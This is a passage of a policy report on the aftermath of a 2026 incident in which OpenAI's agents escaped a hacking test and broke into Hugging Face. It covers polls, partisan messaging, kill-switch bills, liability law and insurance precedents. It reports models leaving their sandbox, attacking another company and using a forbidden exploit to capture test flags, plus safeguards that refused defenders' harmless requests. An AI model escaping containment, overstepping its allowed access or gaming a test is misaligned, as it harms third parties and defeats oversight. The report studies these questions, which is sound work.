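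Political donations made the charge easy to understand. Reuters reported that technology companies and their executives had given more than $300 million to support Trump's 2024 campaign and MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with him. Brockman and his wife gave the committee $25 million in 2025. The donations connected OpenAI's carelessness to a politician whom Democrats already disliked, though they do not show that Trump would have responded differently without them. The resulting partisan split was only partial, because many of Trump's populist supporters also dislike the technology industry.

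Reuters described the critics as a handful of voices. Bannon and Kremer hold no office, and their views are not a reliable guide to what ordinary Republicans thought. Still, a Republican who wanted to blame OpenAI could cite them instead of a Democrat.

### Trump's changing message

Trump at first seemed open to regulation. "We're looking at controls," he told a reporter from the conservative Daily Signal in late July (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Reveals If He's Looking at AI Controls*). He added that he did not want restrictions that would let China overtake the United States. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was in the room. China thus became an argument against restricting AI companies, although nobody was accusing it of the attack.

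Mitchell's article described a larger incident than Hugging Face had reported. It said that the model had carried out more than 17,000 cyberattacks, whereas Hugging Face had counted roughly that many separate actions within one attack.

On September 14, Trump took a much harder line. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), an AP story, reported that he called efforts to limit the technology a "SICK conspiracy" and said he was himself a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI. Stan (2026) reported in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* that he also asked why the heads of AI companies would ever want regulation. He attacked the people who wanted to restrict AI, but he doesn't seem to have disputed OpenAI's account of the break-in.

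Five days later, Trump blamed what he called a hoax on the "Radical Left" and listed it alongside Russia and his two impeachments, according to Stan (2026) in *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails*. He said it had begun with attacks on data centers, the buildings that house the computers behind AI. Stan compared this with a New York Times and Siena College survey of 1,503 likely voters. In that survey, 61 percent opposed building data centers for AI, including 75 percent of Democrats and 47 percent of Republicans, so the opposition Trump blamed on the left was also common in his own party.

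Several Republican politicians did not follow Trump either. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, said that data center companies had dug their own grave. Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026), relaying a report by the broadcaster MS NOW, reported that more than a dozen Republican lawmakers said they took AI risks seriously. Both outlets tend to be critical of Trump, and a dozen is a small share of the Republicans in Congress.

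Trump then softened his tone without accepting strict rules. In early October he announced a task force on AI, led by his director of national intelligence. A month later, Reuters quoted him as saying, "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On November 19, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed any form of robust regulation. Republican voters looking for their party's position between July and November could have found support for almost any view, so it would be surprising if they had moved sharply in one direction.

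### Conservative outlets

Conservative media were divided over the incident. The Washington Examiner's July opinion piece *Hugging Face hack shows why we shouldn't trust AI* predicted that "AI doomers" would use the incident to demand more oversight, and said they had a point.

A far more suspicious commentary appeared in The Daily Wire around September 10. It responded to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could destroy humanity and who had cited the Hugging Face incident in a television interview. The commentary accepted that the AI "went rogue", but called the publicity around Coxon an "op", or influence operation, and suggested that Anthropic wanted regulation to cripple its competitors.

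Its main evidence was that several advocacy groups promoted Coxon's post within 15 minutes and had received money on the advice of a fund linked to an Anthropic investor. This suggests some of the groups may have known about the post in advance, but it does not show that Anthropic arranged the resignation of an employee who was accusing the company of gambling with people's lives.

The commentary also argued that hacking a website is very different from attacking a power plant, because most critical infrastructure is physically separated from the internet. This argument has some merit, but the separation may protect less than the commentary implied. American officials have said that Chinese hackers got into the networks of power and water companies.

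The two outlets' positions were more similar than they appear. The Daily Wire's commentary concluded that it would be unwise to let AI companies do whatever they want and called for controls by people it trusted, which excluded Democrats. Neither piece denied that AI models had broken out of a test and hacked a company. They disagreed about who was exploiting the story and how far to trust them. If this is typical, a partisan split over an AI disaster may begin with a dispute over the motives of the people giving the warnings, long before anyone disputes the cause.

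Calls for regulation in response to Coxon came mostly from one party. The Daily Wire cited a count of 22 governors and members of Congress who had made them, only three of whom were Republicans. This was several days before Trump's "hoax" posts, so his remarks cannot have started the division.

### How large the partisan gap was

Before the incident, Democrats and Republicans hardly differed about the risks of AI. In the October 2025 survey, 48.7 percent of Democrats and 47.0 percent of Republicans thought AI would be very or extremely risky for society. A few days after OpenAI's admission, YouGov (2026) found that 68 percent of Democrats and 56 percent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. That 12-point gap is much smaller than the 41-point gap over whether COVID-19 came from a Chinese laboratory.

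The gap was wider by late September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that it was 22 points on a similar question in an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults. The table compares the polls.

| Poll | Answer counted | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Partisan gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eom and colleagues, October 2025 | AI very or extremely risky for society | 49 | 47 | 2 |
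| YouGov, May 9–11, 2026 | AI moving too fast | 77 | 68 | 9 |
| YouGov, May 29–June 1, 2026 | AI advancing too quickly | 71 | 66 | 5 |
| YouGov, July 25–27, 2026 | AI advancing too quickly | 68 | 56 | 12 |
| AP-NORC, via Labow, September 24–28, 2026 | AI developing too fast | 76 | 54 | 22 |

The incident did not visibly increase concern about the pace of AI. Nationally, 71 percent of respondents said "too quickly" in early May and 63 percent in July, but the polls treated undecided people differently. The three possible answers (too fast, about right, too slow) added up to 100 percent in early May but only 89 percent in July, so about one in nine July respondents had no opinion. Leaving them out raises the July figure to 71 percent, the same as in early May. The difference in method may also partly explain the apparent party trends, in which Republicans became less worried between June and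 July and then held steady through Trump's posts, while Democrats became more worried.

The same adjustment changes the figures for the parties. If 5 to 11 percent of Republicans were undecided in July, 59 to 63 percent of those with an opinion said "too quickly". AP-NORC's poll also left almost nobody undecided, so its figures are best compared with those for early May. Between the two, the figure for Democrats barely changed, from 77 to 76 percent, while the figure for Republicans fell from 68 to 54 percent. Roughly half of that fall seems to have come before Trump called AI risk a hoax.

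Some Republicans may have changed their minds because of the remark, but these polls cannot show it. The fall after July is about as large as sampling error could produce in a group of this size, and it comes from comparing polls by two different companies. Polls by one company asking the same question before and after September 14 would be much better evidence.

Other questions showed gaps of similar size that September. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious". YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in a more recent poll, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 percent.

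The parties still agreed on much. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, with similar shares in both parties. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that the parties differed more over priorities that might compete with that goal. Republicans put more weight on economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats on the environment.

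None of these polls asked what had caused the break-in at Hugging Face. People could agree that AI is moving too fast and still disagree about whether to blame the models, OpenAI or the White House. Most people may have had no view, since few follow the subject closely. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters completed in early June. In that poll, 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues.

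### Telling people about the incident

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) gives some evidence of how people reacted to hearing the story. It describes two rounds of focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women, held on July 28–29 and on August 13 and 20. In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down as they listen, so researchers can see which sentences they like.

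In the first round, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because the heads of AI companies, including Elon Musk and Sam Altman, had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face incident. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Conservatives now found catastrophic risks more plausible and somewhat reluctantly accepted government regulation, though they preferred specific measures to the idea of "more regulation".

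This result makes sense because a conservative who distrusts technology executives has no reason to take their word for a danger, and may suspect them of the same motives the Daily Wire did. An actual event is harder to dismiss as a sales pitch. The result is also encouraging for people who hope a warning shot will persuade both parties, because it suggests that the story had some effect even on an audience unmoved by experts.

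But this was research for a campaign message, not a scientific experiment. Engagious does not report how many people took part or what the dial scores were. Different people probably took part in each round, and Engagious also changed other parts of the script. For example, it dropped an argument that AI makes people dumber and acknowledged that the risks sound like Hollywood. Participants then mentioned films such as *The Terminator*, perhaps partly because of that line. Any of these changes could have helped persuade conservatives.

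The participants also heard only one explanation of the incident, in which an AI had escaped, hacked others and practiced deception. The opposing script praised AI's future benefits and, according to Engagious, was full of weak arguments. Nobody told participants that OpenAI had switched off the safeguards, that the company stood to gain from the publicity, or that the president thought the danger was a hoax. Outside a focus group, they would probably hear all of this, often from people they trust more than a moderator.

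Most participants knew nothing of the incident several weeks after it made headlines. This may be the most useful finding, even from a small sample, because it means that much of the public had not yet chosen an explanation. The first account they hear could matter a great deal, and answers to an early poll would mostly reflect how the pollster described the event.

### Why the incident did not split the parties

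The incident clearly met the first of the four conditions that tend to make a dispute over a cause partisan, because the known facts left room for blaming either the models or the company. But neither account was tied to a party, since Soares and Hutchins were arguing about AI and security, and some people on both the left and the right distrusted OpenAI.

The second condition, a culprit connected with a party, was only partly met. Democrats could tie OpenAI to Trump through the Brockmans' donations and the administration's light regulation. But populist Republicans made the same connection and were angry about it too, so blame divided the Republican Party as much as it divided Republicans from Democrats.

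There is little sign of the third, that the parties' supporters trusted different sources of evidence. OpenAI had confessed, and its victim agreed about who was responsible, so people didn't have to choose between rival investigators. Neither party had much authority on the subject, either. An AP-NORC poll found that 23 percent of adults trusted Democrats more to handle AI, 21 percent trusted Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither.

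Party leaders began sending competing messages only in September, and their messages were about whether to regulate AI, not about what had happened in July. That timing fits a partisan gap that started small and grew later, although part of the growth came too early for Trump's posts to have caused it.

A more harmful incident could meet the second condition much more fully. In June, the administration said it would ask developers to voluntarily submit models with advanced hacking abilities for testing before release, but by early August it had not published details of how the tests would work. If people had died, Democrats would probably have asked why the tests were voluntary, and Republicans who had been content to blame OpenAI would have had a reason to defend the president.

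## What each explanation leads people to demand

Two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, members of Congress were proposing remedies. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) described three: a federal power to shut down AI models, independent security audits, and testing by the National Security Agency before release. At least two of these predated the admission. The draft of the shutdown bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face announced the break-in. Senator Mark Warner had already proposed the testing, and he called the incident "precisely why" the country needed it.

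Politicians often have remedies ready when a disaster happens. The explanation people accept may matter mainly because it determines which of those remedies gets public attention.

### Rogue AI: shutdown powers, pauses and bans

People who blame a rogue AI usually want someone to be able to stop it. The Kill Switch Act, which the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced on July 23, would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. It would apply to systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, if the company earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown and fine a company that disobeyed up to $20 million a day. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office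 of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 percent of voters, including majorities of both parties, supported requiring this ability.

How officials explained the incident would partly determine whether they could use the power. The bill covers conduct "unintended by a developer or operator" that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage. Suppose a criminal builds an agent on a company's model and uses it to disable a hospital network. The developer didn't intend the attack, but the criminal did, and the criminal is arguably the operator. The bill doesn't define "operator", so lawyers could argue about whose intention counts.

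The bill also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The July break-in began in a test, so OpenAI could have argued that the power did not apply, and the government could have replied that Hugging Face's servers were never part of the test. The sponsors cite the incident as a reason for the bill, even though the bill might not have covered it.

Other people want to slow the development of AI itself. In late July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI's model going rogue* (2026) reported it as industry leaders "joining calls for a pause". But as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories want the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing down later, and aren't asking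 anyone to slow down now.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban on superintelligent AI and a pause in advanced development until a new federal agency has written safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, which Sanders's office released on September 3. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the ban would cover any system that matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A strict regulator might apply that to models already on sale.

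The announcement quotes messages that OpenAI's agents sent each other, including "We should obey collective". But it also warns that people could use AI to develop biological weapons, which would be misuse, and it accuses companies of racing ahead without proper precautions. So someone who rejected the rogue AI explanation for July could still find a reason in the announcement to support the bill.

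Campaigners who already wanted a pause gain the most from the rogue AI explanation. Leading AI companies may gain too, because a slowdown that applies to everyone would protect their lead. The AI Daily Brief reported that critics of the petition suspected regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to its advantage. A developer may also prefer to talk about a rogue model rather than its own decision to switch off the safeguards.

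If the explanation is wrong, shutting down the AI leaves the real cause in place. In the invented power failure, a shutdown would stop the agent from opening more breakers, but whoever planted the document could try again with another agent, and the safety lock would still be missing. A shutdown can also do harm if hospitals or power companies depend on the system. The Kill Switch Act would require officials to consider that risk when they write the rules.

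### Human misuse: prosecution and limits on access

If a person used an AI to do harm, people will want that person punished. In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) note in their legal briefing, *AI Gone Rogue*, that the order specifically mentions people who use AI agents to do this.

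The other common demand is to keep dangerous tools away from criminals. On June 12, the Commerce Department used an export-control order to make Anthropic take two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline worldwide, as Gioino (2026) reports in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance*. Officials were worried about hacking. According to Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026), Anthropic reached an agreement two weeks later to make Fable available again, with a new safeguard that would also refuse some harmless requests.

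Such safeguards can hinder defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the records of the July attack, closed commercial models refused to help. The company turned to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which it could run on its own machines. Alex Stamos, an executive at a security company, told Michigan Public that White House restrictions had made American models harder to use for defense. Those restrictions were probably not the only reason. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, Schneier (2026) writes that the big American AI companies had also been trying since April to keep ordinary users away from these abilities.

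Six days after OpenAI's admission, Nvidia used this episode to make the case for a new industry group. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* argues that defenders need powerful models they can inspect and run themselves, and that "blanket restrictions" on open models would weaken defenders. The White House was then considering limits on Chinese open models, according to Semafor's *Nvidia launches new security initiative for open-source AI* (2026). Hugging Face joined the alliance. Neither OpenAI nor Z.ai did, as The Next Web's *A Chinese model saved Hugging Face* noted.

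Both the members and their opponents have commercial reasons for their views. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that if open models win, AI becomes more of a commodity, which could reduce the profits of OpenAI and Anthropic. That outcome threatens Nvidia much less, because it sells chips to people who run either kind of model. Strict limits on open models would help the companies that sell access to closed ones.

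Identifying the attacker changed which side could use the incident. For five days, one of Hugging Face's two guesses was that the attacker had used an unrestricted open-weight model. If that had been right, people who want to restrict open models would have had a strong example. But the attacker was a closed American model, and an open Chinese model had helped with the cleanup.

One incident is weak evidence for either policy. An open model helped the defender here, but it could help an attacker next time, and anyone who downloads one can try to remove its safeguards. OpenAI's agents were dangerous partly because the company had reduced their safeguards. Schneier's argument is a problem for both sides, because he thinks nothing in the incident required the leading companies' models. If he is right, limits on access will only delay similar incidents.

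Limits on public access would not have prevented the July attack, since the agents were inside OpenAI and most of them were copies of a model it had never released. Officials who mistake another kind of disaster for misuse tend to restrict customers when the danger is in the laboratory, or prosecute a user who asked for something harmless.

### Foreign attack: retaliation and a faster race

In *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the California broadcaster KQED asked Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, to imagine that a foreign state had deliberately done what OpenAI's models did. He said people would call it "a dangerous act of cyber-espionage" and that it would eventually lead to an indictment or sanctions. In fact, OpenAI thanked Hugging Face for cooperating and gave the company special access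 to its models, although the stolen credentials and the damage to the servers would have been the same in both cases.

A foreign attack would also create demands that have little to do with punishment. The United States already restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and a Chinese attack would strengthen the case for tighter limits, which might reduce chipmakers' sales abroad. Many people would also want American companies to develop AI faster to defend the country. Domestic AI companies would gain from this, especially if it brought them government contracts or lighter regulation.

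Competition with China was already an argument against restricting American companies. In August, five Democratic senators complained that the administration's unpredictable restrictions on American models were pushing customers toward Chinese ones. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Gioino that price was the bigger reason, though he agreed the unpredictability made matters worse. After an attack, even well-designed restrictions on American companies would be harder to defend.

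Mistakenly blaming a foreign government is probably the most dangerous error of the four, because nobody can undo a military strike, whereas an official can switch a model back on and a court can overturn a fine. People do seem to want less retaliation when they are less certain of the culprit, as the cyberattack experiments found. If a rogue AI were the real cause, speeding up development would also make things worse, because companies would be building more powerful versions of the system that had failed. Mistaking a foreign attack for a malfunction is harmful too, since a government that gets away with an attack has good reason to try again.

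### The NotPetya insurance cases

A foreign attack can also change who pays for the damage. In June 2017, a destructive program called NotPetya spread through updates to Ukrainian accounting software and reached at least 64 countries, including Russia. It infected about 20,000 computers at the drug company Merck within five minutes, and eventually more than 40,000.

Merck's insurance covered all risks of damage except those the policies excluded, such as "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents, in peace or war. Almost $700 million of coverage was in dispute, according to *Merck & Co. v. Ace Am. Ins. Co* (2023), the appeal ruling by the New Jersey Superior Court, Appellate Division. The insurers' consultant had concluded with high confidence that people working for Russia were very likely behind the attack. The insurers conceded that "warlike" might not be the right word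 but argued that any government action showing ill will was "hostile".

The insurers lost in two courts. The appeals court held that the exclusion required military action, so it did not apply to this attack on a civilian software company, whether "a private actor" or a government was behind it. Neither court ruled against the insurers because they had failed to prove that Russia was responsible. New Jersey's highest court agreed to hear the case, but Merck and its insurers settled on confidential terms before it could rule, according to Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024). The food company Mondelez had settled a similar dispute with its insurer over more than $100 million in 2022.

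Attribution may matter more in future claims. Many insurers have since changed their policies to specify more clearly which cyberattacks they cover, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *International Law and Insurance Litigation*. An effort by Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, produced four new versions of the exclusion, according to The Record's *Mondelez and Zurich reach settlement in NotPetya cyberattack insurance suit*. Under some wordings, a finding that a state was responsible could decide the whole claim.

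Merck's policies also covered losses during computer outages that involved no physical damage, but only if a malicious act directed at Merck had caused the outage. If an AI agent had broken in by mistake, the insurers would have had an incentive to call it an accident, and Merck would have had an incentive to call it malicious. A court would then have had to decide whether an act can be malicious when no person intended it.

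### Accident: liability, standards and audits

People who call a disaster an accident tend to blame whoever was careless. They want rules about how much care a company must take, and a way to make it pay if it falls short. After the July incident, six House members from both parties proposed that government-accredited auditors check the security of the most powerful models.

California requires large AI developers to report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but KQED found that the law did not require OpenAI to report this one. The law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes safety evaluations like the one OpenAI was running.

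The best evidence of what the public wanted comes from a YouGov poll in Britain in August 2026. YouGov asked who was most responsible when AI systems broke into other organizations' computers during internal testing, and which rules should exist to prevent it.

| Most responsible | % | Supported rules | % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company that built and deployed the AI | 56 | Legal liability for damage caused by a company's AI | 64 |
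| Individual researchers or engineers | 14 | Stricter government regulation of testing | 61 |
| Government or regulators | 8 | Independent audits before deployment | 42 |
| Company whose systems were breached | 7 | Self-regulation and voluntary codes | 24 |
| Don't know | 14 | | |

The blame figures add up to 99 percent because of rounding. People of all ages blamed the company at about the same rate, but those over 65 were somewhat more likely than others to blame individual researchers (21 percent, compared with 10 to 14 percent).

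The YouGov poll didn't offer the AI itself as an answer, so it can't show how many people thought of the incident as a rogue AI. In Carro and Lagnado's bank experiments, participants who could blame the AI often did. The YouGov question also left out hackers and foreign governments. That was reasonable for an incident that began in a company's own tests, but it means the 56 percent doesn't show how people would choose among all four explanations.

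Since 64 percent of respondents backed legal liability and 61 percent backed stricter regulation, at least 25 percent must have backed both. At least 8 percent supported liability without naming the company as most responsible, so some people want companies to pay even if they think someone else deserves more of the blame.

The accident explanation gives victims someone to sue and auditors new customers. It may give large companies an advantage over small ones, which find audits and insurance harder to afford. A careless company may also welcome the word "accident" if people take it to mean bad luck.

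Even when everyone agrees that nobody meant harm, the blame can fall on the wrong person. Laurie Voss, in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, cites the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, although investigators found that the company had disabled the car's factory-installed emergency braking.

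If the accident explanation is wrong, investigators may fix a procedure and miss the danger. If the AI system tends to pursue goals that nobody gave it, a stronger test environment would contain it for a while, but the tendency would remain when the company released the system. If a foreign state was responsible, fining the company would punish a victim.

### Whether anyone can be prosecuted or sued

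The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intent, and Congress wrote it with human hackers in mind. Voss, a software developer who read much of the legal commentary, concludes there was nobody to charge for the Hugging Face break-in. The models are not legal persons, and nobody at OpenAI meant them to have any contact with the company.

Some lawyers think recklessness could be enough for criminal liability. Cohen and colleagues point to a provision that covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and recklessly causes damage as a result. They think a prosecutor could argue that it was reckless to run powerful hacking models with the safeguards off and some connection to the outside world. But as Voss notes, the provision also requires the access to be intentional, and recklessness about the damage does not prove that it was.

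One of the precedents they cite has the same weakness. In 1991, a court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program had spread through university and government networks and done damage without further instructions from him. But Morris had deliberately released the program onto those networks, whereas OpenAI had tried to keep its agents off the internet.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubts that a criminal case would succeed. In Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?*, he said a company would have to be at least reckless, which he explained as being "substantially certain the crime would occur" and going ahead anyway. That is a stricter standard than disregarding a known risk, which is what Cohen and colleagues have in mind.

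OpenAI had some warning. In May, its researchers and others published a paper on ExploitGym, the test the agents were taking. An earlier model, GPT-5.5, had captured 210 of the flags that mark a successful attack, but only 120 counted because it had reached the other 90 through a weakness it was not supposed to use. With OpenAI's normal safety filters on, none of its attempts got through. So the company knew that its models strayed from their assigned methods and that the filters worked. That might help to prove negligence, but using the wrong method against an assigned target is very different from attacking another company.

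Calo expects later cases to be easier because companies now know that such things happen. The same behavior could therefore be an accident in July 2026 and recklessness a year later, even with identical models and safeguards.

A civil lawsuit has a lower standard of proof, but holding a company liable can still be difficult. Companies are usually liable for what their employees do on the job. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, pointed out that this rule doesn't apply to an AI agent because it isn't an employee. The rule has limits even for human employees. In his example, a nightclub is liable for a bouncer who is too rough at the door, but not for one who leaves his post to attack a romantic rival.

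Calling the agent "rogue" won't necessarily protect its developer, though. Since January 2026, a California law has barred defendants in civil cases from arguing that they aren't liable because the AI acted autonomously. A Canadian tribunal had already rejected a similar argument from Air Canada, that its website's chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own statements. That ruling doesn't bind American courts, and it concerned only bad information given to a customer. Jones Walker, a law firm, thinks an agent's autonomy is unlikely to be a complete defense.

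Weil would go further and make AI developers strictly liable, so they would pay for harm however careful they had been. The law already treats blasting with explosives and keeping wild animals this way. Porcaro makes a similar case in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, and *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) recommends strict liability for some AI harms and compulsory insurance for some uses. Under such a rule, a court would not have to decide whether OpenAI had been negligent or its models had gone rogue.

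One online proposal, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, would extend such liability to criminal law. A commenter objected that someone whose dog bites a stranger should pay the medical bills, but that the law should not treat them as if they had bitten the stranger. This is a good objection. Someone has to bear the loss, so it can be fair to make a person pay compensation even if they aren't guilty, but that reason isn't enough to justify sending them to prison.

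No court has tested any of this against the July incident. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wanted a way to hold companies accountable for such mistakes but said his company would not sue for now.

### Whether the explanation changes what people support

No published experiment appears to have described one AI disaster under all four explanations and measured which policies people then supported. Carro and Lagnado did not ask about policy, and the Engagious focus groups heard only one explanation of the July incident. Without such an experiment, it is an assumption, though seemingly an obvious one, that people who blame a foreign government will want retaliation and people who blame a developer will want lawsuits.

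*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed people in seven countries about whether and how governments should regulate AI. People who saw AI as riskier or knew more about it supported regulation more, while political ideology and trust in government made no clear difference. This suggests that a dispute over a disaster's cause need not destroy support for regulation in general. But the study did not describe a disaster to respondents, and its combined results could hide a partisan split in one of the countries.

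The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could describe the same blackout to everyone, randomly vary the cause that investigators reported, and ask about shutdown powers, prosecution, retaliation and liability. Another group could read that investigators disagreed. About 400 people in each group would usually be enough to detect a 10-point difference in support for a measure between groups given different explanations. Detecting whether that difference was 10 points larger among Republicans than Democrats would take roughly four times as many people.

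Without such evidence, the main guide to which remedies follow from each explanation is what politicians and companies propose, and that may not reflect what the public wants. In the British poll, people supported several remedies at once, whereas a lobbying group usually wants one.

### Remedies that several explanations support

Some remedies would be useful whatever had caused a disaster. The table shows what each could do under the four explanations.

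| Remedy | Rogue AI | Human misuse | Foreign attack | Accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records of what agents do | Show how the agent departed from its instructions | Show who asked for the harm | May help to trace who was behind the user | Show which safeguard failed |
| Prompt incident reports | Warn other developers of the behavior | Warn them of the method | Alert intelligence agencies early | Warn them of the fault |
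| Outside testing and audits | May reveal dangerous tendencies | May reveal weak safeguards | May reveal poor security | May reveal careless procedures |
| Ability to shut a system down | Stops the agent, if it does not resist | Works only if a company hosts the model | Works only if a company hosts the model | Limits the damage |
| Strict liability | Developer pays | Developer may blame the user | Developer may blame the attacker | Developer pays |

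Records are the easiest of these to defend, because people on every side of a dispute need them to make their case. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes a bill, the AI AGENT Act, that would require certain agents to record their actions and stay within limits a user had authorized. Some companies would object to the cost, and users to the loss of privacy, but neither objection depends on what caused a particular disaster.

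The Kill Switch Act would require a company to preserve its model and activity records once the government had ordered it to act. But the government could give that order only after deciding that an incident covered by the act had occurred, which may depend on whether the developer intended the AI's behavior. Officials might therefore have to settle part of the dispute before securing the evidence for it. They could subpoena records in the meantime, but only those the company had kept. Requiring preservation after any serious failure or break-in, whatever the suspected cause, would be safer.

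Reporting rules have a similar weakness if they cover only some explanations. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), an opinion piece on Lieu's website, describes Moran's separate AI Incident Reporting Act, which would give developers seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents. That list covers all four explanations. A narrower rule can miss a lot, as California's exemption for safety evaluations shows.

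People who disagree about nearly everything else support outside testing, but they would keep supporting it in a dispute only if they trusted the testers. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) notes that much of the commentary on the outside investigation of the July incident concerned the investigation's limits. An auditor whom the company chooses and restricts will not convince people who already suspect the company.

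Shutdown powers and strict liability are more vulnerable. A shutdown order achieves nothing if the attacker has downloaded the model and is running it elsewhere. Under strict liability, nobody has to prove that the developer was careless, but in the invented power failure the developer could still argue that the saboteur or the contractor caused the harm. A law could make the developer pay anyway and then recover the money from whichever of them was responsible. That would compensate the victims sooner, but it would also make a developer pay for a foreign attack it could not have prevented.

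All these remedies would be easier to agree on before a disaster than after one. Lieu and Moran, who belong to different parties, drafted their bill before they could have known which company's reputation the next incident would harm. If investigators found after a disaster that one party's officials had approved the system that failed, that party would have a reason to oppose even a record-keeping rule.

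## Whether official inquiries bring agreement

Governments usually promise an inquiry when people can't agree on what caused a disaster. Two large power failures show what an inquiry can do once people have rival explanations. Politicians argued about both within days, and experts published their findings within a year. Both failures had several causes, like the invented one, though neither dispute was about AI.

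### Texas, February 2021

In February 2021, a winter storm froze power plants and gas wells across Texas. According to Fox Weather's *Texas blackouts caused by frozen power generators, gas facilities* (2021), plants on the state's main grid lost an average of 34,000 megawatts for more than two days, leaving 4.5 million Texans without power. More than 200 people died because of the storm.

*Most Voters Didn't Believe Disinformation About the Texas Power Outages* (Deiseroth and Mulholland, 2021) describes how two leading Texas Republicans, Governor Greg Abbott and Representative Dan Crenshaw, used cable news and social media to blame the outages on renewable energy and frozen wind turbines. Many Democrats instead blamed natural gas and the state's light regulation.

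The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, began a joint inquiry on February 16, while people were still without power. They published their final report on November 16, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC and NERC issued final report on the 2021 winter freeze* (2021).

They found that the main cause was frozen equipment at power plants, followed by frozen equipment at gas wells and processing plants, which cut off fuel. FERC's *Final Report February 2021 Freeze Underscores Winterization Recommendations* attributes 87 percent of the outages caused by fuel problems, not of all outages, to natural gas. Some wind turbines also froze. Power cuts at gas facilities accounted for 21.5 percent of the fall in gas production, and some of those cuts may have come from the rolling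 blackouts that the gas shortage had helped to cause.

The best poll with results by party was taken in late March 2021, eight months before the final report. The Texas Politics Project (2021) asked 1,200 registered voters how far various factors had contributed to the storm's damage. The table shows the share who called each one a major factor.

| Factor | Republicans (%) | Democrats (%) | Partisan gap (points) |
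|---|---|---|---|
| Human error in operating the grid | 49 | 46 | 3 |
| Unprecedented storm | 75 | 62 | 13 |
| Power plants not prepared for cold | 69 | 85 | 16 |
| Gas facilities not prepared for cold | 54 | 76 | 22 |
| Too much reliance on renewable energy | 50 | 21 | 29 |
| Too much reliance on fossil fuels | 9 | 44 | 35 |
| Policy failures by Texas lawmakers | 32 | 77 | 45 |
| Climate change | 8 | 64 | 56 |

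The gap was smallest for human error, which embarrassed neither party, and much larger for the state's Republican-led legislature and for climate change. Most voters in both parties already accepted what regulators would later call the main cause. When the pollsters asked for the single biggest factor, 24 percent of Republicans and 22 percent of Democrats chose unprepared power plants. Only 19 percent of Republicans chose renewable energy, though half had called it a major factor.

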